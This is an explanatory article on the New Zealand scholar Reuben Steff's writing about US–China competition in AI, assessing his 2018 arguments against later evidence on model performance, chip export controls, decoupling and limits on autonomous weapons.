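# Reuben Steff on US–China rivalry in artificial intelligence and emerging technology

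## Who is Reuben Steff, and what has he written about AI and great powers?

Reuben Steff is a New Zealand scholar of international relations who writes about nuclear deterrence, New Zealand's foreign policy, and the rivalry between the United States and China. Since 2018 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the fields in which the two powers compete. For most of that time he taught at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and he now works at Mendel University in Brno, in the Czech Republic.

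A modest share of Steff's work is about AI: a blog post, some interviews, an advisory paper, two book chapters, a policy paper on the separation of American and Chinese technology, and a later article on a defence partnership that covers AI among other things. Most of these texts are short, and he wrote several for officials or the general public. He takes a theory of how rival states behave, which he learned largely from the history of nuclear weapons, and asks what it implies for AI, without studying the inner workings of AI systems. His claims therefore depend a good deal on whether the theory applies to AI.

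### Career

Steff gave the fullest account of his career in *Academic Spotlight*, an interview with the New Zealand defence and security magazine Line of Defence. He traced his interest in world affairs to his parents, particularly his American father. He spent nine years at the University of Otago, finishing with a doctorate on nuclear deterrence and great-power competition from 1945 to 2014. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. *Reuben Steff*, his author page on the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, lists his 2014 book on deterrence and American missile defence from President Truman to President Obama.

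He then spent two and a half years at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, working in the International Security and Disarmament Division and the Strategic Policy Division, according to Asia Media Centre's *Reuben Steff*. He stayed involved with government after he moved to Waikato. Lowy Institute's *Reuben Steff*, a profile from an Australian think tank, describes him as a regular participant in policy work for the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the prime minister's department. His writing on AI reflects this background and often returns to what New Zealand's government should do.

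Steff moved to Brno recently. The host of his Auckland talk on 20 March 2025 still introduced him as a senior lecturer at Waikato (New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, 2025). By the time of Martin Zubko's podcast episode *New Zealand's Geopolitics* (2026), he was at Mendel University. Zubko calls him a senior lecturer there, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr Reuben Steff* lists him as an assistant professor.

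### The texts on AI, 2018 to 2026

In May 2018, just after a week of research in Washington, Steff wrote *Emerging Technologies*, a long post on his blog The Kiwi Strategist. He called it a "brain dump" and asked readers to forgive its scattered approach. Parts of it report what unnamed people in Washington told him, including one who thought it "a pipe dream" that humans would keep the final say over machines on the battlefield. The post is better evidence of what Steff was hearing and thinking that spring than of whether any of it was true. He also announced a programme of research with a Waikato colleague, Joe Burton, and most of his published work on AI over the next three years came out of that partnership.

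The post is his most careful attempt to define emerging technologies. He found no common definition. People used the term for products just reaching the market, for older technologies only now maturing, and for research with a large possible payoff, such as quantum computing. In practice the term covers new or newly mature technologies whose effects on security remain unsettled. Steff's main classes were AI, 3D printing, nanotechnology, robotics, biotechnology and "big data", and he stressed that each contains many distinct technologies.

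He put more weight on what he called convergence, meaning that these technologies speed one another up and that assessing them separately is a mistake. Governments and universities do assess them separately, because they divide the work among specialists, and few experts in machine learning also know biotechnology. Steff expected countries that learned to use several technologies together to gain an early advantage. His warning is sensible, but a category that includes both 3D printers and quantum computers supports few general claims, and he set most of these technologies aside when he turned to the balance between states. He named AI as the technology likely to matter most in the near term, and quantum computing as perhaps having the most potential in the long term.

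A shorter, more public version came out within weeks as Asia Media Centre's *Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century* (2018), a written interview dated 1 June 2018. Steff linked to it soon afterwards in a blog note, *Artificial Intelligence and it's Strategic Implications for US-China Relations*, describing it as "out yesterday". The headline is bolder than Steff was, since he described an arms race in technology but left open whether the American or the Chinese system would come out ahead.

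*Defence, Security and Emergency Response* (Steff and Burton, 2018) is the best-referenced of that year's texts, and the least known. In it, Steff and Burton advised a project of the Australian Council of Learned Academies on how AI might change New Zealand's armed forces, police and emergency services. According to the footnotes, they consulted their online sources on 31 July 2018, so they finished it no earlier than that. They drew heavily on American work, above all a Congressional Research Service report and the writings of the defence analyst Paul Scharre, and added little evidence of their own. The uses of AI they discussed ranged from swarms of cheap drones that one soldier might command to software for sorting social-media messages after an earthquake. In a radio interview on 30 December, RNZ's *Reuben Steff* (2018), Steff said New Zealand's military was not ready to adopt AI as fast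 as it would have to.

The research programme led to an edited book, *Emerging Technologies and International Security* (2021). The publisher, Routledge, gives 2021 as the copyright year, while Steff's biographies say 2020. The Line of Defence interview, which has no date either, helps with both problems. The interviewer treated the book as already out. Steff mentioned New Zealand's recent general election, held in October 2020, and the "incoming Biden administration", which took office on 20 January 2021. The interview must therefore fall between November 2020 and January 2021, and the book had appeared by then. (Steff had given the same magazine an earlier interview, Dynon (2018), in *Small State Syndrome*, about New Zealand's position between Washington and Beijing.)

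Steff mentioned AI only briefly in the later interview. He spent more time on worsening US–China relations, which he thought were speeding up technological decoupling, the separation of the two countries' supply chains, data, standards and research. He wrote about decoupling in his policy paper for the NZUS Council, a New Zealand body that promotes ties with the United States.

From 2023 his attention shifted towards New Zealand's own alignment. That May the Lowy Institute published his short piece *AUKUS + NZ = win-win*. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its second part, Pillar II, covers advanced non-nuclear military technology, including AI. In November he gave a talk in Wellington, *Our region is now a strategic theatre* (New Zealand Institute of International Affairs), on how New Zealand was responding to China's rise. An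 academic version of the AUKUS argument, *The strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar 2*, appeared in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in October 2024, although one of his profiles dates it to 2025.

His latest book, *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, came out in late 2024, though some of his biographies say 2025. None of its nine chapters has AI in its title. The publication lists that accompany his Australian Institute profile and the 2026 podcast include nothing specifically on AI from 2025 or 2026. The podcast's running order covers topics from the Treaty of Waitangi to the war in Ukraine but has no segment on technology. The profile and the podcast both still list AI and the global balance of power as one of his research interests. On this evidence, his main statements about AI itself date from 2018 to about 2021, before the systems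 that now dominate the subject existed.

Some of these texts are better evidence than others. Anyone can read the blog post, the Asia Media Centre interview, the paper with Burton and the later Line of Defence interview in full and check Steff's wording. The Routledge volume and the 2024 book are commercial publications, and only summaries and chapter lists are freely available. The AUKUS article is available only as an abstract, and the talks only through an announcement. A summary is enough to establish what Steff concluded, but it rarely shows how he reached that conclusion.

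### The design of the Routledge volume

Steff edited the book with Burton and Simona Soare, then an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies. They organized it by "levels of analysis", a standard way in international relations to study one subject at several scales. The subtitle, *Machines, the State, and War*, appears to play on Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959), in which Waltz asked whether wars come from human nature, the make-up of particular states, or an international system with no authority above states.

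The part of the volume on the international system is mainly about whether new technology changes the relative strength of states. It includes James Johnson's chapter on China's challenge to American leadership in innovation. The next part covers the state and how technology changes what governments do and how they fight. It includes chapters on drones under President George W. Bush and on Russian information warfare. The last part covers society, with chapters on 3D-printed firearms and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic audio or video), which give private actors abilities that once required a government.

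Both of Steff's chapters on AI are in the part on the international system. He wrote "Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Small States" alone, and "Artificial Intelligence and the Military Balance of Power: Interrogating the US-China Confrontation" with Khusrow Abbasi. The small-states chapter could have gone in the part on the state, next to questions of budgets and institutions. Its placement among the chapters on the great powers presents a country such as New Zealand chiefly as subject to outside pressures.

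### How a deterrence specialist sees AI

Steff uses "great-power competition" to mean sustained military, economic and technological rivalry between the strongest states. His view of the US–China rivalry grew more pessimistic over time. In the 2018 blog post, he wrote that China did not appear to pose an obvious ideological threat to the United States, and that by most assessments Washington did not want another Cold War. By the winter of 2020–21, he saw a consensus in both American parties that the contest was ideological. The summary of the 2024 book, which came after most of his writing on AI, describes a rivalry with "the makings of a Second Cold War".

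Steff's work draws on realism, which holds that states can cooperate but must in the end rely on themselves for security, because nobody stands above them to enforce agreements. One of realism's central ideas is the balance of power, which refers both to the distribution of military and economic strength among states and to their efforts to stop a rival from dominating. In the Line of Defence interview, Steff gave an example of the United States balancing against China. As China's forces grew, the US Senate Armed Services Committee backed a Pacific Deterrence Initiative to pay for more flexible bases, better missile defences and stronger alliances in Asia.

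In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe as a result, and they respond in kind. Missile defence, the subject of Steff's early research, is a standard example. Suppose two states each have enough nuclear missiles to retaliate after an attack, so neither dares to strike. One then builds interceptors, meaning only to shield its cities. The other has to consider that its rival might now strike first and use the interceptors to stop the few missiles that survive. So it builds more missiles, or missiles that are harder to stop, and both states end up spending heavily without becoming safer. Steff published an article on one such reaction, Russia's response to American missile defence between 2001 and 2008.

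Steff's 2018 blog post uses the reasoning of the security dilemma without using the term. He observed that trading algorithms designed only to make money could in theory set off a financial crash, and that competing firms have little short-term reason to restrain them. He thought the same might hold for autonomous systems in war. With Burton he made the point more directly. The United States then had rules against fielding fully autonomous lethal weapons, but if a rival fielded them, those who held back would be at a disadvantage and face growing pressure to follow. Each side's fear that the other will get such weapons is enough to create this pressure, even if neither wants machines that kill without human control.

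His training also shows in the examples he chose. His example of what AI could do with large amounts of data was tracking every American submarine. To a student of deterrence this is alarming, because missile submarines are hard to find and so guarantee that a country can retaliate even after a surprise attack. He went further on quantum computers, suggesting that one might reveal the position of every nuclear submarine, silo and bomber an adversary had. That overstates what such machines do. A large quantum computer could break some common forms of encryption, but it would not collect data, and a submarine that is not transmitting produces nothing to decrypt. His concern about AI is more defensible, because software that combines readings from many sensors could plausibly make submarines easier to find.

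In his blog post, Steff likened AI to nuclear weapons as something no major state could risk missing out on, but he did not work out who would deter whom, or with what threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) later took the comparison further in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that AI could upset the balance of power, and proposed preventing this with a specific form of deterrence based on states' ability to disable one another's most dangerous AI projects.

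There are two reasons to be careful with his approach. First, Jim Rolfe (2026), reviewing *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, objected that Steff leaves smaller states a choice between accepting Chinese dominance and resisting it, and gives little space to theories in which countries gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Rolfe was writing about regional security, but the objection also applies to AI, where an analyst using a theory that expects rivalry will tend to find it. Second, realism takes states as its main actors, yet Steff himself noted in 2018 that private companies, with commercial motives, were leading the development of these technologies and would often rather sell to the whole world than to one army. The volume's chapters on society take some account of this, but the balance of power between Washington and Beijing is harder to measure when firms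 own much of the relevant technology.

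## How does Steff describe the AI race, and has his account held up?

Steff made his case about the AI race in the May 2018 blog post and softened parts of it in the Asia Media Centre interview a few weeks later. His argument is coherent, though its steps are scattered across the post.

### The argument of 2018

Steff wrote that AI in 2018 was where nuclear weapons had been 80 years earlier, and that no major state, and perhaps no minor one, could risk falling behind. Taken literally, that means 1938, when chemists in Berlin first split the uranium atom, seven years before the bomb. He thought an arms race was already starting, and quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. The remark is good evidence that some leaders believed this, but not that it is true.

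Steff argued that countries that fell behind would suffer because data had become a source of power, and whoever made sense of it fastest would gain a large military advantage. A state could map a rival's satellites by running algorithms over images, manifests and stolen files, and use the same methods to find the weaknesses of politicians it hoped to influence. He also thought relying on such systems was dangerous because a rival could feed them false data. In the interview, he added that privacy rules like the European Union's might slow Western economic growth while China collected personal data freely.

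Convergence between technologies made the AI race even more important, because a lead in AI would also bring a lead in the other technologies it speeds up. But private firms were ahead of governments, so a government that wanted AI's military benefits had to find a way to get them from those firms.

Steff thought China was better prepared to do that. Beijing had published a national plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it had more control over its agencies and companies, so it could act "like a symphony". In Washington, agencies had different priorities, and nobody had the authority to write an AI strategy for all of them. The Trump administration had proposed cutting research funding, which Steff attributed partly to excessive faith in the private sector. The Pentagon bought slowly, preferred to keep work in-house, and was spending its budget increase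 on tanks and ships. He conceded that betting on new technology could waste enormous sums. Still, he suspected that only an outside shock, a "Sputnik moment" like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, would bring the American government and its companies together.

Steff was more even-handed in the Asia Media Centre interview of 1 June, where he mentioned American efforts that the post had left out, including the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office set up to draw on commercial technology. He didn't forecast whether the decentralised American system or the directed Chinese one would win, so testing his account means examining his reasons.

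### The nuclear comparison and the chapter with Abbasi

Horowitz (2018) offered a strong alternative to the nuclear comparison in the same month as Steff's post. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* argued that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than any particular weapon. The difference matters for Steff's conclusion because few states can build a bomb, and having one changes a country's position at once, while commercial technology spreads. Horowitz reasoned that if armies use algorithms closely related to civilian ones, a country that moves first will struggle to keep its advantage, and the competition may look like the one over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. On that view, a state that falls behind can often catch up, and China's progress since then fits this better than it fits the nuclear case.

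The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has some value. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne accepted it to the extent that both technologies offer new military capabilities that could upset the balance of power. He even thought nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI, because they did not change the psychology of strategy. But Steff's claim that no state can risk falling behind depends on the more specific claim that AI would give the leading state a decisive advantage, and he never explained how it would.

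His chapter with Khusrow Abbasi on the US–China military balance should be where he worked this out, but neither its text nor its abstract is freely available. The only substantial account of it appears to be İlgi Doğa Albasar's 2023 review of the volume by Steff and colleagues. Albasar summarises the chapter together with James Johnson's on Chinese innovation, without saying which author argued what. Between them, the two chapters report that the American defence community expects AI to transform the distribution of power, and that Washington fears losing its first-mover advantage. They cast doubt on the popular analogy with the Cold War space race. They also describe a contest among many powers, in which AI narrows the gaps between the great powers and helps technically advanced smaller ones.

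That last argument shouldn't be credited to Steff and Abbasi, since it may well have come from elsewhere. *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies* (2022), a separate chapter, makes it in very similar terms. Albasar also says that this part of the volume treats AI as enabling other technologies, rather than as a weapon in itself. That view is close to Horowitz's and fairly different from the blog post's, but it doesn't show that Steff changed his mind.

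The prediction of a contest among many powers, whoever made it, has not come true at the frontier of AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes AI as dominated by two countries, while the European Union, India, Japan and others hope for an advantage in some part of the industry. Russia, which Steff named in the interview as a third competitor, is not on Segal's list of middle powers.

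### Who leads, and by how much

American companies still build the most capable models. According to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

That average covers several years and may overstate the current gap. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026. This comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, but it is relevant because most Chinese labs publish their models, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission.

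Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in Chinese performance at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. A Chinese model can be a few points behind the best American one while only matching what American labs had half a year earlier.

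The strongest case for China in 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July. It ranked third in the world soon afterwards, according to the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and the newsletter writer scaling01 counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Companies tend to choose tests on which their products do well, so winning only 12 of 35 against Claude Fable 5 suggests that a real gap remained.

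The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Computing power explains much of the remaining American lead. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Steff's largest omission is that he did not discuss chips in either of the 2018 texts. He treated data as the scarce resource, but American controls on selling chips to China later became a central part of the rivalry.

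None of these measurements covers military strength, which is what Steff cared about most. *China Bets Big on Military AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that nobody can know which country is ahead there. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) notes that researchers at Georgetown University have gone through thousands of the Chinese military's requests for AI proposals from 2023 and 2024. Such requests, however, are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it can use. The public tests show which country has the better chatbot or coding assistant, but how much of that advantage reaches the armed forces depends on the organisational questions Steff raised.

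### The symphony and the companies

Segal broadly agrees with Steff about China. The Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, and Segal counts the stability of that relationship as one of China's advantages.

The results look less orchestrated, and competition among many companies seems to have done at least as much for China as central coordination. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu as the Chinese "national champions". Alibaba has done well, and by Luong's count developers had built more than 100,000 variants of its Qwen models by March 2026. But the companies that surprised American observers were start-ups. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. The summary of *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat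 than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China.

The state's influence is easier to see in the conditions around the industry, such as its electricity supply. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman said that China has more spare electricity than the United States and is adding more. That helps data centres, whoever owns them. The plan's deadline is still four years away, but so far China has been a fast follower and has not gained the first-mover advantage it sought.

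Steff was right that companies would lead the American effort, but he underestimated how far they could go without much government direction. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI had passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. The American faith in the private sector that Steff criticised has proved justified, at least in building the most capable models.

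American firms sell to the whole world, as Steff feared, but the leading ones keep control of their models and charge for access. Chinese labs have made their work much more widely available, including to rivals.

The Pentagon is more willing to buy from AI companies than it was in 2018. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) records awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But buying from companies has not given the Pentagon control over them. In late 2025 and early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It declared the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as a sign that it is still unsettled whether firms or the state will govern AI. These contracts also don't address Steff's original complaint that no one had authority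 across departments.

The DeepSeek shock of 2025 came closest to Steff's Sputnik moment. But the federal government paid for much of the response to Sputnik, while technology companies are providing most of the money for new AI data centres. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, cited estimates that this spending would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

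Steff expected competition to work against restraint, and he thought these technologies tended towards greater independence from human control anyway. He reported, but did not endorse, an unnamed contact's view that keeping the final say with humans was a pipe dream.

So far militaries have not gone as far as Steff expected. In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, the scholar Anthony King examined Russian, Ukrainian and Israeli operations and found that algorithms now help to gather intelligence, plan operations and choose targets, but that people keep the final authority, according to a review in India's World. King's findings also support Steff's claim about data, since these armies use AI to sort information quickly. The findings are less reassuring about the future, because a commander can keep formal authority while approving machine recommendations too fast to examine them. The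 pressure Steff described would first reduce the time available for each decision.

Steff wrote in 2018 that tight regulation of AI looked unlikely but perhaps not impossible, because states had banned chemical weapons with fair success despite their use in Syria. His view that tight regulation was unlikely has held up. Leading nations have generally shown little interest in regulating military AI, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes an unofficial dialogue in which American and Chinese experts have met since October 2019, but such talks cannot bind either government.

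Chemical weapons are a weaker precedent for an AI ban than they first appear. AI's civilian uses do not by themselves rule out a ban, since many chemical weapon ingredients have civilian uses too. But inspectors can visit a chemical plant, measure what goes in and out, and watch a stockpile being destroyed. Software has no stockpile to inspect, and an update can remove a drone's need for human permission. States also gave up chemical weapons partly because they had found them of limited use on the battlefield, and few generals would say the same about AI.

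### Quantum computers and submarines

Steff's boldest claim was that a quantum computer could locate an enemy's whole nuclear force. He reasoned that everything from criminal payments to military hardware leaves a digital signature on a network somewhere, and that a quantum computer could both acquire and sift through those signatures.

A quantum computer would help with only part of sifting data, and not with acquiring it. It can represent many possible answers at once, but reading the result yields only one, so it is faster only on problems whose structure lets an algorithm make the right answer likely to appear. One such problem is factoring large numbers, for which the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method in 1994. Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic depends on factoring being hard. The known quantum attacks gain far less against ciphers in which both sides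 already share a secret key, and a longer key restores most of the protection.

Even where the code-breaking works, someone must first have intercepted the message. An intelligence agency that has stored a rival's encrypted traffic for years could one day read it, and might learn about patrol plans, maintenance schedules or weaknesses in a command system. That is a serious danger, but it would not reveal the current position of a silent submarine, which its own navy may know only roughly.

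Among the other targets on Steff's list, missile silos do not move, and satellites can photograph them without a quantum computer. Bombers and mobile launchers communicate more than submarines do, so decrypted messages could reveal where some of them are. In the interview, Steff left out submarines and spoke of sifting through "potentially encrypted data", a claim that is much easier to defend.

### Is "race" the right word?

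Steff spent his week in Washington just as this language was catching on, and his post is partly a record of the mood at the time. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a magazine article of October 2018, and talk of an arms race was already widespread in the American media by the summer of that year.

Critics object that a race needs a common finish line, and that the two countries have different goals. Chan of Brookings said that American labs are focused on artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any mental task a human can, while China mainly wants to spread AI through its factories, hospitals and government offices. If so, a lead of several months on capability tests matters less. Edelman added that people in Washington often use the word "race" to justify policies chosen for other reasons.

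He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and found further complaints that the cold-war framing serves technology firms hoping to avoid regulation, feeds militarisation and makes cooperation harder. Some of the critics they cite compare it to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. A historian of deterrence should take that comparison seriously. On AI itself, however, the charge of exaggeration has not held up well. One critic relied on a count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, but by the summer of 2026 a Chinese model ranked third in the world.

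Steff could give a good reply that does not require the two governments to want the same thing. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), argues that rivalry grows when states cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A model that schedules deliveries for a factory can help to schedule them for an army. If Washington cannot tell which use China intends, it has to allow for the military one, and Beijing has the same problem. This is the security dilemma again, and there is some evidence for it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated a private company's achievement as part of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*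 (June 2026) that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance.

This answers the objection about different aims and makes "arms race" a better description than "race", since an arms race needs only mutual fear. But it does not support the stronger claim that no state can risk falling behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the case where that claim looks most convincing, a contest to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and argues that racing would be self-defeating. If rivals can steal the work of an American project, the United States gains no lasting lead. If they cannot, they have reason to attack before the project succeeds. In the more ordinary uses Steff had in mind, such as analysing intelligence and coordinating drones, a country that fell a few months behind would be at a disadvantage but could catch up, as Chinese labs have repeatedly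 done.

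## What does Steff expect from the separation of American and Chinese technology?

Steff expected technological decoupling to continue, and his paper for the NZUS Council set out three ways it might go. The paper does not seem to be publicly available. The only account of it is a press report of a 2021 event, which covers what he thought was driving the split and his mildest and most severe scenarios, but not the middle one.

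In the mildest scenario, the United States and China carry on much as they were. In the most severe, a "technological Cold War", New Zealand has to choose one supply chain and loses access to the other. Unfortunately, the scenarios leave a gap between these extremes, where events since 2021 have fallen.

### How the two systems come apart

Governments started the separation, but companies and engineers do much of it. Nvidia, for example, designs its advanced AI chips in California, largely with American software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they also need specialised memory, mostly from South Korea. A Chinese company training a large AI model wants thousands of these chips.

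Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods or knowledge to named countries or firms. Washington can block a sale from Taiwan to China even if the chip never enters the United States, because it claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It used this power in October 2022. According to the Perth USAsia Centre's *Understanding microchips Part 2* (2024), the new rules also forced foreign companies that use American technology to stop supporting Chinese chip factories and designers. China therefore lost access to the best chips and much of the help it needed to make its own.

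A blacklist targets a company instead of a product. The United States blacklisted the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei in 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Blacklists can also cause trouble for third countries. RNZ (2021) noted that iFLYTEK, a Chinese company blacklisted over its part in the repression of Uyghurs, had been working with New Zealand's Massey University.

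Rival standards separate the two countries' technology more slowly, but the separation is harder to reverse. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software platform and must rework them to run well on Huawei's chips. Once a Chinese company has done that work, it has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if Washington lifts its export controls. Mobile networks are less divided. Huawei's 5G equipment follows the same international standard as its European competitors' equipment, so a country can exclude Huawei without cutting its phones off from China's networks.

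### Steff's explanation, and what it leaves out

Steff attributed the separation to each side's desire to control data and advanced technology, and to their disagreement about how the internet should be governed. The United States has traditionally favoured a global network run jointly by companies, technical bodies and governments, while China holds that each state should control the internet within its borders. If data is a source of power, as Steff argued in 2018, neither government will want its rival's equipment carrying its citizens' messages.

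This explains the fights over Huawei and the video app TikTok well, but it explains the chip controls less well, because a processor sold to a Chinese data centre gives China computing power without giving it any American data. Washington's reason was closer to that of Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, whom the Perth USAsia Centre quotes as saying that America should not supply technology "that could be used against us". This is the logic of the security dilemma, which Steff's general theory covers even though his two causes barely do.

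Steff appears to have written almost nothing about semiconductors or export controls. In his Line of Defence interview, he warned that New Zealand relied too heavily on just-in-time supply chains and the cheapest price, but the strategic goods he named were fertiliser, fuel and basic medicines. The record on chips can therefore test his broad expectation that the two systems would separate, but he made no detailed forecast about chips to test.

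### Would a full split cost too much?

Ainikki Riikonen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected at the same event in 2021 that a complete separation would cost everyone too much. That October, Stephanie Segal, Matthew Reynolds and Brooke Roberts (2021), also in Washington, made a similar case for targeted decoupling in *Degrees of Separation*.

China's importance as a customer supports Riikonen's view. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, puts China's share of global semiconductor revenue at 65.6% and warns that a sudden break would force American chipmakers to find other buyers quickly. That share looks too high, since American industry figures are usually nearer a third, but losing even a third of the market would hurt. The separation has been selective, with American controls concentrated on advanced chips and the equipment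 for making them, while trade in ordinary electronics has continued.

However, the argument from cost has two weaknesses. Governments can separate in small, affordable steps and never have to decide whether the total is worth it. Each further step also costs less as China develops substitutes. And New Zealand could face the most severe scenario without a complete split. A small country that can buy Chinese fridges and American aircraft still faces a hard choice if both powers insist on exclusive use of their chips or networks. Capie and Hamilton-Hart observed in *The Economics-Security Nexus in the US-China Trade Conflict* (2020) that the shift from a trade war to a "tech war" creates difficulties for third parties that don't want to take sides.

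### American chip controls since 2022

Nvidia responded to the first controls by designing slightly slower chips for China. The US Commerce Department found these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to CSIS (2025), and restricted a much larger set of chips in October 2023. More rules followed in December 2024 and January 2025.

The record fits a steady move towards Steff's most severe scenario until 2025, when the move became much less steady. In April, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision within months. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule let officials consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips case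 by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This episode is hard to explain with a theory built on great-power rivalry, since Washington was allowing sales of a strategic technology to its main rival in return for a share of the proceeds.

Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that, until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, and Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of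 Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the announcement came in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China and amid divisions within the administration over chip sales. Officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

### China's response and the smuggling problem

China has responded partly by steering its companies away from American chips, even ones they could legally buy, which gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. It has also used its hold on raw materials. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which it suspended for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping that month.

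Both governments are decoupling through these measures, as Steff said. The most severe scenario has not arrived because each side still has something the other needs, and each has backed off when the other threatened to withhold it.

Smuggling also keeps the two systems connected. More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly two kilowatts for each processor and its supporting equipment, that would be around 750,000 processors. The figure is second-hand and is weak evidence on its own, but American lawmakers are taking the problem seriously. They are examining whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers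 Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also faced questions about the smuggling of American chips into China when he testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, ABC News reported.

Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from April, argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That seems right given how close Chinese models have come to American ones, though China might have come closer with unlimited chips.

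### Technology as a privilege

In his 2018 blog post, Steff suggested that if tension grew between New Zealand's main security and trade partners, access to high technology might become "a privileged offering" to states willing to support one side. He gave the idea only one sentence, but it has held up better than most of the post.

President Biden's administration came close to writing the idea into law in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule divided the world into three tiers with different levels of access to advanced chips, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI diffusion rule*. New Zealand was in the top tier with 17 other close partners. Most countries, including Singapore and Israel, were in the middle tier and could buy only a limited number of chips. China and Russia were in the bottom tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies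 had to start complying.

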